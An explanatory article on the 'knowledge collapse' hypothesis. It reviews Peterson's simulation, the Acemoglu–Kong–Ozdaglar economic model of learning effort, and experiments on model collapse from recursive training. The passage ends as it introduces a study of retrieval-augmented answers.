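# Knowledge collapse: does AI-mediated knowledge narrow what humanity knows?

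## What knowledge collapse means, and Peterson's simulation of it

Knowledge collapse is the hypothesis that easy access to answers from AI systems will shrink the knowledge that people hold, use and renew. It mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions in fluent prose. Even correct answers could cause this, because if millions of people receive the same one and stop looking for others, the range of what they collectively know narrows.

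Language models lean towards common answers, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trace this to every stage of building and running them. Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of text, so repetition reinforces a fact that appears thousands of times, while later adjustments can overwrite a fact that appears once. In post-training, developers then refine the model on chosen examples and human preferences. One proposed reason why this stage narrows the output further, listed in *Sample What You Say* (2026), is that the preference data favour answers that look typical. When the model writes, the software usually discards the least likely next words, and the right word for an obscure fact may be among them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of meaning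 in repeated answers from the open model Olmo 3. The two fully post-trained versions kept 34% and 38% of the original model's variety.

The missing material belongs to the long tail, the many rare, specialised or unconventional items far from the centre of a distribution. A small share of facts accounts for a large share of mentions on the web, and most facts appear rarely. Badhe and colleagues include in the tail minority languages and dialects, local customs, specialist fields and sparsely digitised history. They cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant signs.

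Innovation may depend on this material. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of topics and cited journals were about five times more likely than a random paper to reach the top 10% by citations. This is a correlation, and it concerns unusual combinations more than rare facts, but someone has to know the distant material before anyone can combine it with something else.

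### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Andrew J. Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, introduced the term "knowledge collapse" in an April 2024 preprint, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Peterson (2024) argues that people who rely on AI will reach a narrower and narrower range of knowledge.

Two years later, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) used the same term for something else in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They argue that people will stop making the effort that renews shared knowledge. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of their work, describes the end point as a state in which society's useful general knowledge "gradually disappears over time".

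Model collapse is a fault that develops in AI models when developers train each one on the output of its predecessors. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare cases vanish first and the output eventually shrinks to a very narrow range. Peterson calls his concern the inverse of model collapse because he asks what happens to the distribution of knowledge among people.

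Each of these processes can occur without the others. A company could avoid model collapse by keeping AI text out of its training data, while its customers all read the same few answers. A chatbot could give varied answers and still remove a student's reason to learn the subject. A model could collapse in a laboratory while everyone else went on using libraries. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article by hand using its list. No detector of AI text would flag the article, because a human wrote it, but it still passes on the model's narrow answer, as Peterson fears.

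So an experiment on models that learn from their own output is not yet evidence that people know less, and a fall in people's study effort is not evidence that the available answers have narrowed. The processes may well reinforce one another, for example if a degraded model offers its users a narrower choice, but that link needs separate evidence.

### Peterson's definition

Peterson defines knowledge collapse as "the progressive narrowing over time (or over technological representations)" of the information available to people and of what they perceive as available and useful. Perception matters to him as much as availability. A document in an archive helps nobody if everyone thinks it isn't worth the trip.

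Peterson's plainest example is a user who asks a chatbot what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". He objects that the reply presents one position as if it were the whole field, instead of outlining the main schools of economic thought. He thinks this may be a bigger problem than hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, because users can often check a concrete fact, but many real questions have no single verifiable answer.

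In an appendix, Peterson sorts knowledge by how accessible it is. Some knowledge that communities once had is now lost, such as the full Roman recipe for concrete. Other knowledge is available to anyone who searches hard enough. People actually think with a much smaller set, their working knowledge. For example, a doctor who wonders which animal infected a patient starts with the species that come to mind. Peterson calls what a community considers both possible to know and worth knowing its "epistemic horizon". He defines collapse as a progressive shrinking of working knowledge and of the horizon, relative to everything that communities once knew. He also gives a strict mathematical definition, in which the variance of the distribution of knowledge (its spread around the average) goes to zero over time, until only a single point remains.

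### How the simulation works

Peterson's simulation follows a community of 25 learners over 100 rounds. In each round, a learner can put in the effort to get a sample of the truth, get an AI version with less effort, or do nothing. Sampling the truth stands for reading the whole book or digging through the archive, and using the AI version stands for reading a two-paragraph summary.

Peterson's model represents the truth as a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal curve. The middle represents common knowledge and the tails represent rare knowledge. A learner who pays full price receives a random point from the whole curve. A learner who uses AI receives a random point from the same curve with both tails cut off at a set number of standard deviations from the mean. AI in this model therefore omits rare knowledge but never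 returns anything false.

Every point that a learner obtains enters public knowledge. To draw the public curve, Peterson takes the 100 most recent points, places a small bump on each and adds the bumps together, a technique that statisticians call kernel density estimation. He then measures the gap between the public curve and the truth as a Hellinger distance. For two curves p and q it is

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

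The distance is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Learners are rewarded for bringing the public curve closer to the truth. The reward for a sample is the Hellinger distance between the two before the sample minus the distance after it. In Peterson's example, public knowledge is 0.5 from the truth, a new sample brings it to 0.4, and the reward is 0.1. The model then scales the reward by a personal factor, since some learners are more able or more optimistic than others. Peterson compares this reward to a patent, which pays an inventor for something that also benefits the public. When the tails of the public curve grow thin, a sample from the tail should earn a larger reward, which gives learners a reason to return to neglected knowledge. Peterson wanted the model to allow for this because people can choose their sources, unlike a language model, which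 has no choice over its training data.

Learners cannot know in advance what a sample will be worth, so they go by experience. They keep one estimate for full samples and another for AI samples, and after each round they move each estimate part of the way towards the rewards that everyone has just observed. The learning rate sets how far. At a rate of 0.05, an estimate of 0.10 followed by an actual reward of 0.02 drops by a twentieth of the gap, to 0.096. (The preprint prints this rule with its sign reversed, so that the estimate would move away from the evidence. Peterson's results, in which faster learning helps, fit the ordinary rule.)

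The harm arises because learners are rewarded only for samples that bring the public curve closer to the truth, but every sample is added to that curve, whether it helps or not. Peterson justifies counting every sample on the grounds that the public has too little attention to check each claim, so it relies on the sum of all voices. When many learners choose the cheaper samples, they add to the middle of the curve and thin its tails for everybody.

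In some runs, a new generation also arrives every few rounds and takes the public curve it inherits as the full extent of what there is to know. From then on, even a full-price sample comes from a curve with the inherited curve's narrower spread, and the AI cut-off tightens in proportion. If a whole generation bought only AI samples with the cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations, the spread would fall to roughly two-fifths of its old value before the next generation began. Peterson suggests that these generations can represent human generations or links in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages edited with AI.

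### What the simulation found

In the default run the cut-off is at 0.75 standard deviations, a new generation arrives every 10 rounds and the learning rate is 0.05. Peterson reports these distances after nine generations:

| Price of the AI sample | Hellinger distance from the truth | Multiple of the no-discount distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 | 1 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 2.4 |
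| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 4.4 |

The multiples in the table are calculated from the distances, while the preprint reports 2.3 and 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference for 2.3 but not for 3.2, so either 3.2 or one of the distances behind it must be wrong. The abstract of the journal version, *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (*AI & Society*, 2025), repeats the 2.3 for the 20% discount but gives no multiple for the 50% discount, so the 20% result is safer to cite.

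The larger the discount on the AI sample, the more public knowledge bunches around the centre. Without a discount, learners try the AI sample only often enough to notice that it is worth less, and the public curve settles close to the true one.

### What the result depends on

Peterson chose the cut-off rather than measuring it. A cut at 0.75 standard deviations removes about 42% of his t-distribution, which is a severe assumption about what AI leaves out. When he set the cut at two standard deviations, which removes only about 5%, the effect was minimal, and when he set it at 0.25, which removes nearly 80%, the effect was large. Much of the headline figure therefore depends on a number that researchers would have to measure in real systems.

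A different simulation shows how much a rule of this kind can affect the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated people who consult a language model and together edit a shared knowledge base. The whole base collapsed into one topic, but it had been limited to its first 100 items. When the limit was removed, the collapse disappeared, and the design was discarded.

Real language models have no cut-off at a fixed distance from the average. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a knowledge base extracted from a language model. Of its entities, 83.6% occurred fewer than five times, and in a random sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, the large public database, though some of these may be inventions. According to *Sample What You Say*, models that keep giving the same answer when asked for a random draw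 can still describe the full distribution correctly when asked for it. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of answers. The simulation's cut-off is a better description of how people use these systems, asking one plain question and accepting one answer, than of what the systems contain.

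The turnover of generations matters even more, because knowledge doesn't collapse without it. At worst, the tails beyond the cut-off get thinner and then the distribution stabilizes. When Peterson adds turnover, the loss rises sharply, and by about the same amount whether a new generation arrives every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. His definition of collapse requires a progressive narrowing, so the case for collapse, rather than a one-off loss, depends on the assumption that newcomers mistake the knowledge they inherit for all there is.

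That assumption is strong. In the simulation a newcomer has no way to recover the lost tail, whereas a real one can read old books. Peterson's defence is that people may not bother, because they may assume that earlier generations would have pursued a line of knowledge if it had been worth anything. He mentions Aristarchus of Samos, who put the sun at the centre in the third century BCE. Later readers might have been more receptive to the idea if his works had not been neglected. This is a reasonable explanation of how neglect can lead to more neglect, but it doesn't provide the rate that the simulation needs.

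People who learn quickly from past rewards can prevent much of the damage. Peterson varied the learning rate from 0.001, where people hardly react to past rewards, up to 0.1. Fast learning made up for larger discounts, and slow learning did little harm when the discount was modest. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related simulation by Collins and colleagues. It builds on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying others, though easier than learning for oneself, need not leave a population better off. The paradox remained when they added an AI system, but disappeared when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer failed.

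Peterson's model, though, gives its learners information that real people can't have. They see exactly how far each sample moved public knowledge towards the truth. Peterson concedes in his appendix that a community cannot directly observe the limits of its own horizon, and he warns against too much faith in rational learners.

Other simplifications tend to make the result gloomier. In the simulation, every point in the tail is true and worth having, but some of what real models stop producing is simply wrong. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, say that more uniform output is not a problem in itself, since post-training should make answers less toxic and more accurate. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of variety among correct answers from the loss of mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the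 correct answers, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. The simulation also gives AI no way to make a full sample easier to get. Yet Peterson points out that digitising archives can bring obscure sources to a wider public, and a tool that helps people search those archives would work against the collapse he describes.

Peterson repeated the runs with fatter tails and with a nearly normal curve. Fatter tails made the outcome worse, mainly when AI samples cost less than 70% of the full price, but the shape of the curve mattered less than the other settings.

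Peterson answers the complaint that knowledge is not a bell curve by calling the distribution "simply a metaphor". He picked a well-understood curve with a big centre and long tails, and he does not claim that truth really lies along a single line. This answers the complaint, but it also means that numbers such as "2.3 times further from the truth" have no counterpart in a real society. The reasoning about incentives can still carry over: a discount on the common answer can leave everyone worse informed, even though each buyer gets something true.

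### When the harm stays small, and what Peterson would do

Peterson names three conditions that limit the harm. People must know that niche and eccentric views may be valuable, and keep seeking them out. AI systems must not rely on one another's output. AI answers must represent the full range of knowledge as well as possible. These conditions match the settings that mattered in the simulation, which were the learning rate, the turnover of generations and the cut-off.

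Peterson wants safeguards against complete reliance on AI, but he does not think his results justify a ban. He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, one person should read the book and report what the summary distorted. He argues that governments already protect rare knowledge by funding scholarship and art that the market would neglect, and he asks for attention to the income of journalists who do original reporting.

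Peterson calls for a concerted effort to distinguish human text from AI text, so that AI systems don't come to depend on one another's output. He also recommends preserving access to original documents, for example through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as its training. The hand-written film list in *RAG Collapse* is a problem for both ideas, because the content of text labeled "human" may still have come from a model, and retrieval protects the tail only if the fetched documents are not themselves copies of a model's answer.

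Peterson's remaining proposals concern the answers themselves. Developers often tune models on human feedback, and he wants them to allow for his suspicion that people by default prefer one simple answer over a survey of views. He would also like training data to cover more languages and more kinds of people. In schools, he wants students to ask whether a chatbot's answer is true and how much of the range of possible answers it covers.

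## The economic model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar

In Peterson's simulation, knowledge narrows because easily obtained AI answers leave out less common knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a theoretical working paper from February 2026, describes how knowledge can be lost even when the AI's advice is excellent. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue that good advice takes away people's reason to learn for themselves, and that this learning keeps shared knowledge up to date. They believe theirs is the first theoretical analysis of how AI agents affect collective learning over time, and their literature review does not discuss Peterson.

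### A doctor's two kinds of knowledge

A doctor with a puzzling patient needs general knowledge, such as how the disease works and which drugs treat it, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms and physical condition. As she works through the case, she learns mostly about the patient, but also a little about the disease. What she learns about the disease reaches other doctors when she discusses the case with them or writes it up.

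A doctor's reward comes from treating her patient, but what she learns also helps other doctors. This is a learning externality, a benefit to others that the learner does not take into account. In the model, each doctor's contribution is too small to give anyone a reason to work harder, but together the contributions maintain the general knowledge that every doctor relies on.

Suppose an AI agent reads the patient's file and recommends a treatment. In the basic version of the model, the agent supplies only context-specific knowledge. The doctor gains less from studying the case herself, so she puts in less effort, and her small contribution to general knowledge shrinks. Other doctors do the same, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. This can lead to further decline, because a doctor who understands diseases poorly gains little from examining a patient closely and so has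 less reason to learn.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. They say a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease may be unable to treat it. Total collapse depends on this assumption. If knowing about the patient had any value on its own, the doctor would make some effort even without general knowledge, and that effort would raise the stock of general knowledge above zero. The assumption suits advice that a person has to interpret. It is less suitable for an agent that acts by itself, such as the future trading system in the paper's example, because an investor can profit from a good trade without understanding it.

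### How the stock of knowledge changes

The model represents general knowledge as a community's estimate of a fact about the world that keeps changing. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of that estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance. A high X means a reliable estimate, and an X of zero means that the community knows nothing. From one period to the next,

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

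Here E is total learning effort, λ is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is the rate at which the world changes. New learning adds to the stock of general knowledge, and then changes in the world make the estimate less reliable.

Suppose that Σ² is 0.1, the stock is 2 and this period's effort adds 0.5. The stock rises to 2.5, which means a variance of 0.4. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.5, so the next period starts with a stock of 2 again, which makes 2 a steady state. If people permanently halved their contribution to 0.25, the stock would fall towards about 1.46. In the full model, they would respond to the smaller stock by cutting their effort further.

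Knowledge in this model is lost by going out of date, not by being forgotten. If Σ² were zero, the stock could never fall, however little anyone learned. The model therefore fits a doctor's knowledge of which infections are circulating much better than a mathematician's knowledge of a theorem. It also describes what a community knows, not how well individuals can think. Popular accounts of the paper have blurred this distinction, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026).

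### Why the threshold is an elasticity of 4

Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on the effort elasticity, the percentage change in learning effort when the reward changes by one per cent. In the model, the cost of effort e is e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. People work until the cost of a little more effort, e^(α−1), equals the reward for it, so the elasticity is 1/(α − 1). If the reward falls by 10%, effort falls by 19% at an elasticity of 2 and by 41% at an elasticity of 5.

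A community that has lost nearly all its general knowledge will recover if people supply more effort than it takes to maintain the little that is left. Setting X(t+1) equal to X(t) in the law of motion gives the effort needed:

λE = Σ²X²/(1 − Σ²X)

When X is very small, this is close to Σ²X². A tenfold fall in X then cuts the effort needed 100-fold, because an estimate that is already vague has little precision left to lose.

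People's effort also falls as X shrinks. In the model, an estimate is good enough if it lies within a fixed distance of the truth. When X is tiny, the possible errors in the general estimate are spread so widely that its chance of being good enough is proportional to √X. Learning about one's own case is useful only if the general estimate is good enough, so the reward for that learning is proportional to the same chance. Effort therefore varies as √X raised to the power of the elasticity.

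If α is 1.5, the elasticity is 2, and a tenfold fall in X cuts the effort people supply only tenfold. That is still more effort than is needed to maintain knowledge, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, the elasticity is 5, and the same fall in X cuts effort about 316-fold, which leaves too little to maintain knowledge, so it keeps falling. The effort supplied and the effort needed fall at the same rate when the elasticity is 4. When X is near zero, more accurate AI lowers effort by a constant factor, so it does not change this threshold.

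The threshold of 4 depends on how the model links private effort to public knowledge. In one extension, a person's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β instead of e, where e is effort, and the threshold becomes 4/β. If β is 0.5, a doctor who cuts her effort to a quarter still contributes half as much as before, and the threshold rises to 8. If β is 2, the threshold falls to 2. Researchers would have to measure both β and the elasticity to know whether a profession is in danger.

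### What more accurate AI does

Below an elasticity of 4 there is no trap. Any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive steady state. More accurate AI still lowers that steady state, and as accuracy grows without limit, effort, general knowledge and welfare all tend to zero. (Zero welfare here means doing no better than people with no information.)

Above 4, the model has two stable outcomes, a high stock of knowledge and none at all, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high steady state until the two meet. Past that level of accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever stock the community starts with. The high steady state is still well above zero when it disappears, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large long-run loss of knowledge. Just before this point, better AI leaves doctors less informed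 about their own patients, because the drop in their own effort outweighs the improvement in the advice. The proof also allows for communities that pool knowledge so poorly that their stock would collapse even without AI.

In the model, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls, provided that people already know enough about their own cases. Successive improvements in advice bring smaller gains, while losing general knowledge does more harm as the stock shrinks. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". The proofs don't rule out a best level of zero, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

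The best level of accuracy can also be close to the level that causes complete collapse. When the elasticity is above 4 and the community pools knowledge on a very large scale, the best level approaches 1/α of the collapse level. If α is 1.2, accuracy 20% above the best level would destroy the stock of knowledge.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes an economic model by Baumann and colleagues with different assumptions. In it, people choose between effort and a generative model whose benefit declines with use, and welfare can also fall below its level before AI.

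### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

Kallel and El Louadi object that AI can create general knowledge as well as use it. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They call the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge the model's most consequential one and the easiest to challenge with evidence.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar drop this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, which is knowledge that AI generates without human learning. Synthetic data adds a fixed amount to the stock in every period, so the stock can no longer reach zero. In the numerical example above, AI that added 0.5 per period would keep the stock at 2 even if nobody learned anything. They conclude that their main results still hold, because more accurate advice still lowers the stock for any given amount of synthetic data. But they hold that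 amount fixed while the advice improves, and the same technical progress could easily raise both. When Kallel and El Louadi let the AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, better AI can increase what the community knows.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar expect synthetic data to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. They cite theorem-proving systems that rely on proof assistants, programs that check mathematical arguments. AI has become a major source of new knowledge in these areas. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes the dread and excitement among mathematicians after AI tools settled many open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

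People are no longer the only producers of general knowledge in mathematics. But theorems don't go out of date, so the model gives little reason to fear collapse there. Medicine is a harder case because diseases change and a computer cannot check a new treatment the way it checks a proof. The paper warns that where checking is slow or costly, AI output is likely to feed on itself instead of adding information.

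AI could also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant might help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report. This would raise λ in the law of motion, which has the same effect as pooling everyone's knowledge more widely. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also extend their model to AI that improves pooling. Even if pooling grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy, general knowledge tends to zero as long as the growth rate is less than half the effort elasticity. Above that rate the proof no longer applies. They don't estimate the actual rate.

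### How people respond

The paper doesn't estimate the effort elasticity either, which Kallel and El Louadi see as the central gap. They argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers will keep learning because of licensing, liability and reputation, while people whose effort nobody monitors may quickly stop. A single elasticity for the whole economy can't show these differences. The paper partly supports their argument, since it lists compulsory years of medical training among the things that make effort less elastic.

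Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. However, they define the elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward, so their estimate could not be compared directly with that threshold. They also propose testing whether AI advice deteriorates as public knowledge declines, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. But the model's equations hold the AI's accuracy fixed and only the usefulness of its advice falls, so finding that AI remained accurate would not refute the model.

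The people in the model are identical and live for one period. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out the older experts who maintain knowledge as their main work. These experts don't work for the reward that AI takes away, so they would keep contributing when novices stopped. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive.

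In the equations this contribution acts just like synthetic data, as Robbins notes, and removes the steady state at zero. But the stock could still be very low, and novices have to learn before they can become experts. The paper cites work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks can interrupt the passing on of skills learned on the job. If AI discourages today's young doctors from learning, there will be fewer experienced ones in thirty years.

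People may also move their effort to other tasks. A doctor who spends less time on routine diagnosis might spend more on research or unusual cases, and so add more to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say that the mechanism would fail if people did this systematically. They cite studies in which AI helped customer-support agents resolve issues and professionals finish writing tasks faster, but faster work doesn't show how they used the saved time. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar mention in their introduction an extension in which people choose the direction of their learning. However, its equations contain only one kind of effort and change how much general knowledge that effort yields. Nobody in the model can switch to a different task, so the model doesn't answer this objection.

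### Better pooling or less accurate advice

The safest remedy in the model is to pool human knowledge better, which always raises welfare. When a doctor's findings reach more colleagues, the same effort adds more to the stock of shared knowledge, and the larger stock makes further learning more worthwhile. Pooling also lowers the tipping point, but its protection grows slowly. At large scales, each tenfold increase in pooling raises the AI accuracy a community can tolerate by only about the same fixed amount.

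The MIT Stone Center gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. Kallel and El Louadi favour this remedy because a country can build such institutions without an international agreement. The economist Thiemo Fetzer also accepts the basic mechanism. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, he blames a financial system that profits from predicting people's behaviour and gives too little reward for checking and replication. He argues for public institutions that reward verification but offers no measurements.

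*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that does cite Peterson, suggests that it matters who does the pooling. In its model, nobody chooses how much to learn. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds its output back to them, so it soon learns from beliefs it helped to form. The measure of success is how close the final consensus comes to the average of all the original evidence.

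A majority whose members mostly listen to one another already has too much influence on the consensus, and an AI system can increase that influence. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving it more than 80% of the training weight makes the consensus worse than it would be without AI. When the system updates too fast, almost no choice of weights improves learning in every network considered, though a fast system could still help in some of them, since the networks and patterns of AI use vary widely. Using separate systems for separate topics improves learning on every topic, assuming that each system trains on the people who have evidence about its topic and that those people rely on it more than others do.

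The more drastic remedy in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* is to make AI advice less accurate by deliberately adding random noise. For communities with an elasticity above 4, the paper derives a two-phase policy. First, a temporary moratorium on AI advice makes people learn for themselves until general knowledge is safely above the tipping point. Then the regulator permits AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level. The moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of general knowledge is already high enough, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is still below the best level of accuracy. If the stock has already fallen below the tipping point that applies without AI, even a permanent ban would not prevent its collapse.

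The paper judges policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so welfare lost during the moratorium doesn't affect the result, however long the moratorium lasts. Patients who received worse treatment in the meantime would still be harmed. Robbins comments that humans "did not solve the provisioning problem by garbling the food supply".

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce a cap. No developer wants to make its own product worse, accuracy is hard to define in law, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an international limit. A regulator would also need to know the best level of accuracy, which depends on quantities the paper does not measure. Kallel and El Louadi think limits within single professions are more realistic than a general cap, because several professions already restrict the form advice may take. A tax is another possibility. *Generative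 AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a different externality, in which AI-generated material lowers the quality of future training data, and recommends taxing AI in a competitive market but subsidising it when a few firms dominate.

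## Tests on language models: training on AI text and the range of answers

Experiments on AI-generated training data are older than either theory of knowledge collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint in 2023 and published the final version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained later versions on the output of earlier ones.

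The 2023 experiment measured the damage as perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, perplexity rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. This is a real decline, but a milder one than the word "collapse" suggests. The later models mostly wrote text that the first model was also likely to produce, plus some that it would never have produced.

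### Why rare cases disappear first

A bell curve shows the basic mechanism. Draw 100 random points from the curve, fit a new curve to those points, draw 100 points from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the observed points most probable. It measures their spread around their own average, which fits them better than the true average does, so it slightly underestimates the variance. With n points,

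expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 points, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value.

Correcting the underestimate doesn't stop the spread from shrinking. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a corrected version in which the variance stays the same on average. Chance still moves the variance up or down in each generation, and these changes multiply, so a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original variance. In all 25 of the paper's simulated runs, the spread headed towards zero.

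Their results also show that collapse can be very slow, because the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, and real training sets are enormous. They proved that a word occurring λ times in the original text has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. A word that occurs once has at least a 9.5% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that occurs 100 times has a chance above 99.99%. These figures account only for chance in sampling, and real models also lose material because they learn their training data imperfectly.

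### Keeping the human text

In the experiments above, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping the earlier data and adding to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. The next model learned from either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Replacing the old stories raised the error on test stories, while adding to them kept it level or lowered it. The larger amount of data was not the main reason, because models trained on equally large sets of only AI-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

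Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, the expected squared error grows by the same amount in every round, without limit. If data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other studies that found bounded error when data accumulate.

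GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so that test shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whether people or models wrote it. The average error can also stay bounded while rare details disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

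In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all their earlier data, which they consider unrealistic. They also conclude that the threat to rare cases is real. Two of them had also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

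*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* gives some idea of how much human text a model needs. It describes another test on OPT-125m, in which each generation learned from a mixture of fresh human text and the previous generation's output. The first model had a perplexity of 47. The results after ten generations were:

| Human text in the mixture | Perplexity | Rare words remaining in the training text |
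|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Adding a little human text stops the decline, but with 10% human text, nearly a third of the rare words are still missing. The test may also understate the danger, because every generation restarted from OPT-125m's original weights, the numbers that store what it learned from human text. A simpler model without this stored knowledge lost four-fifths of its rare words in 12 generations of training on AI text alone.

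Old human text is less useful when the facts change. In the same paper, φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a given fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact changes between generations. The share of facts that the models get right settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

If copying is perfect (σ = 1) and fresh text supplies a fifth of the facts in each generation, the models eventually get every fact right, provided the facts don't change. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, accuracy settles at 71%, and an archive can't close the gap because it contains the old answers. In a test with 2,000 invented facts, the equation predicted the models' accuracy to within three percentage points on average for all but the most common facts.

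The usual remedy for model collapse assumes a supply of fresh human text. As in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, this requires people to keep finding things out, and the supply could shrink if they ask a chatbot instead.

### Several models instead of one

Another possible remedy is to use many different models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025, since revised) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models again.

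The single model did best at first, when it had the most human text to learn from. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly but improved. With larger models, the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the AI text with human text in every round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which number of models was best.

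Despite the paper's title, this is an experiment on model collapse. It had no human participants, and its measure, perplexity, shows how well the models predict Wikipedia text. Adding models to a group also reduces the text each one trains on. In a group of 16, each model trains on only a sixteenth of the deteriorating text, which may protect it. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the result, but their further tests suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. They didn't test their groups with all the original text kept in the training data, so it is unclear how much using several models would add to that simpler remedy.

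### When a model finds its own answers

AI text can also affect answers without retraining, because the documents a model retrieves to answer a question may contain its own earlier answers. *RAG Collapse*, an August 2026 study by two researchers at the company Graphite, tested this with 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?"

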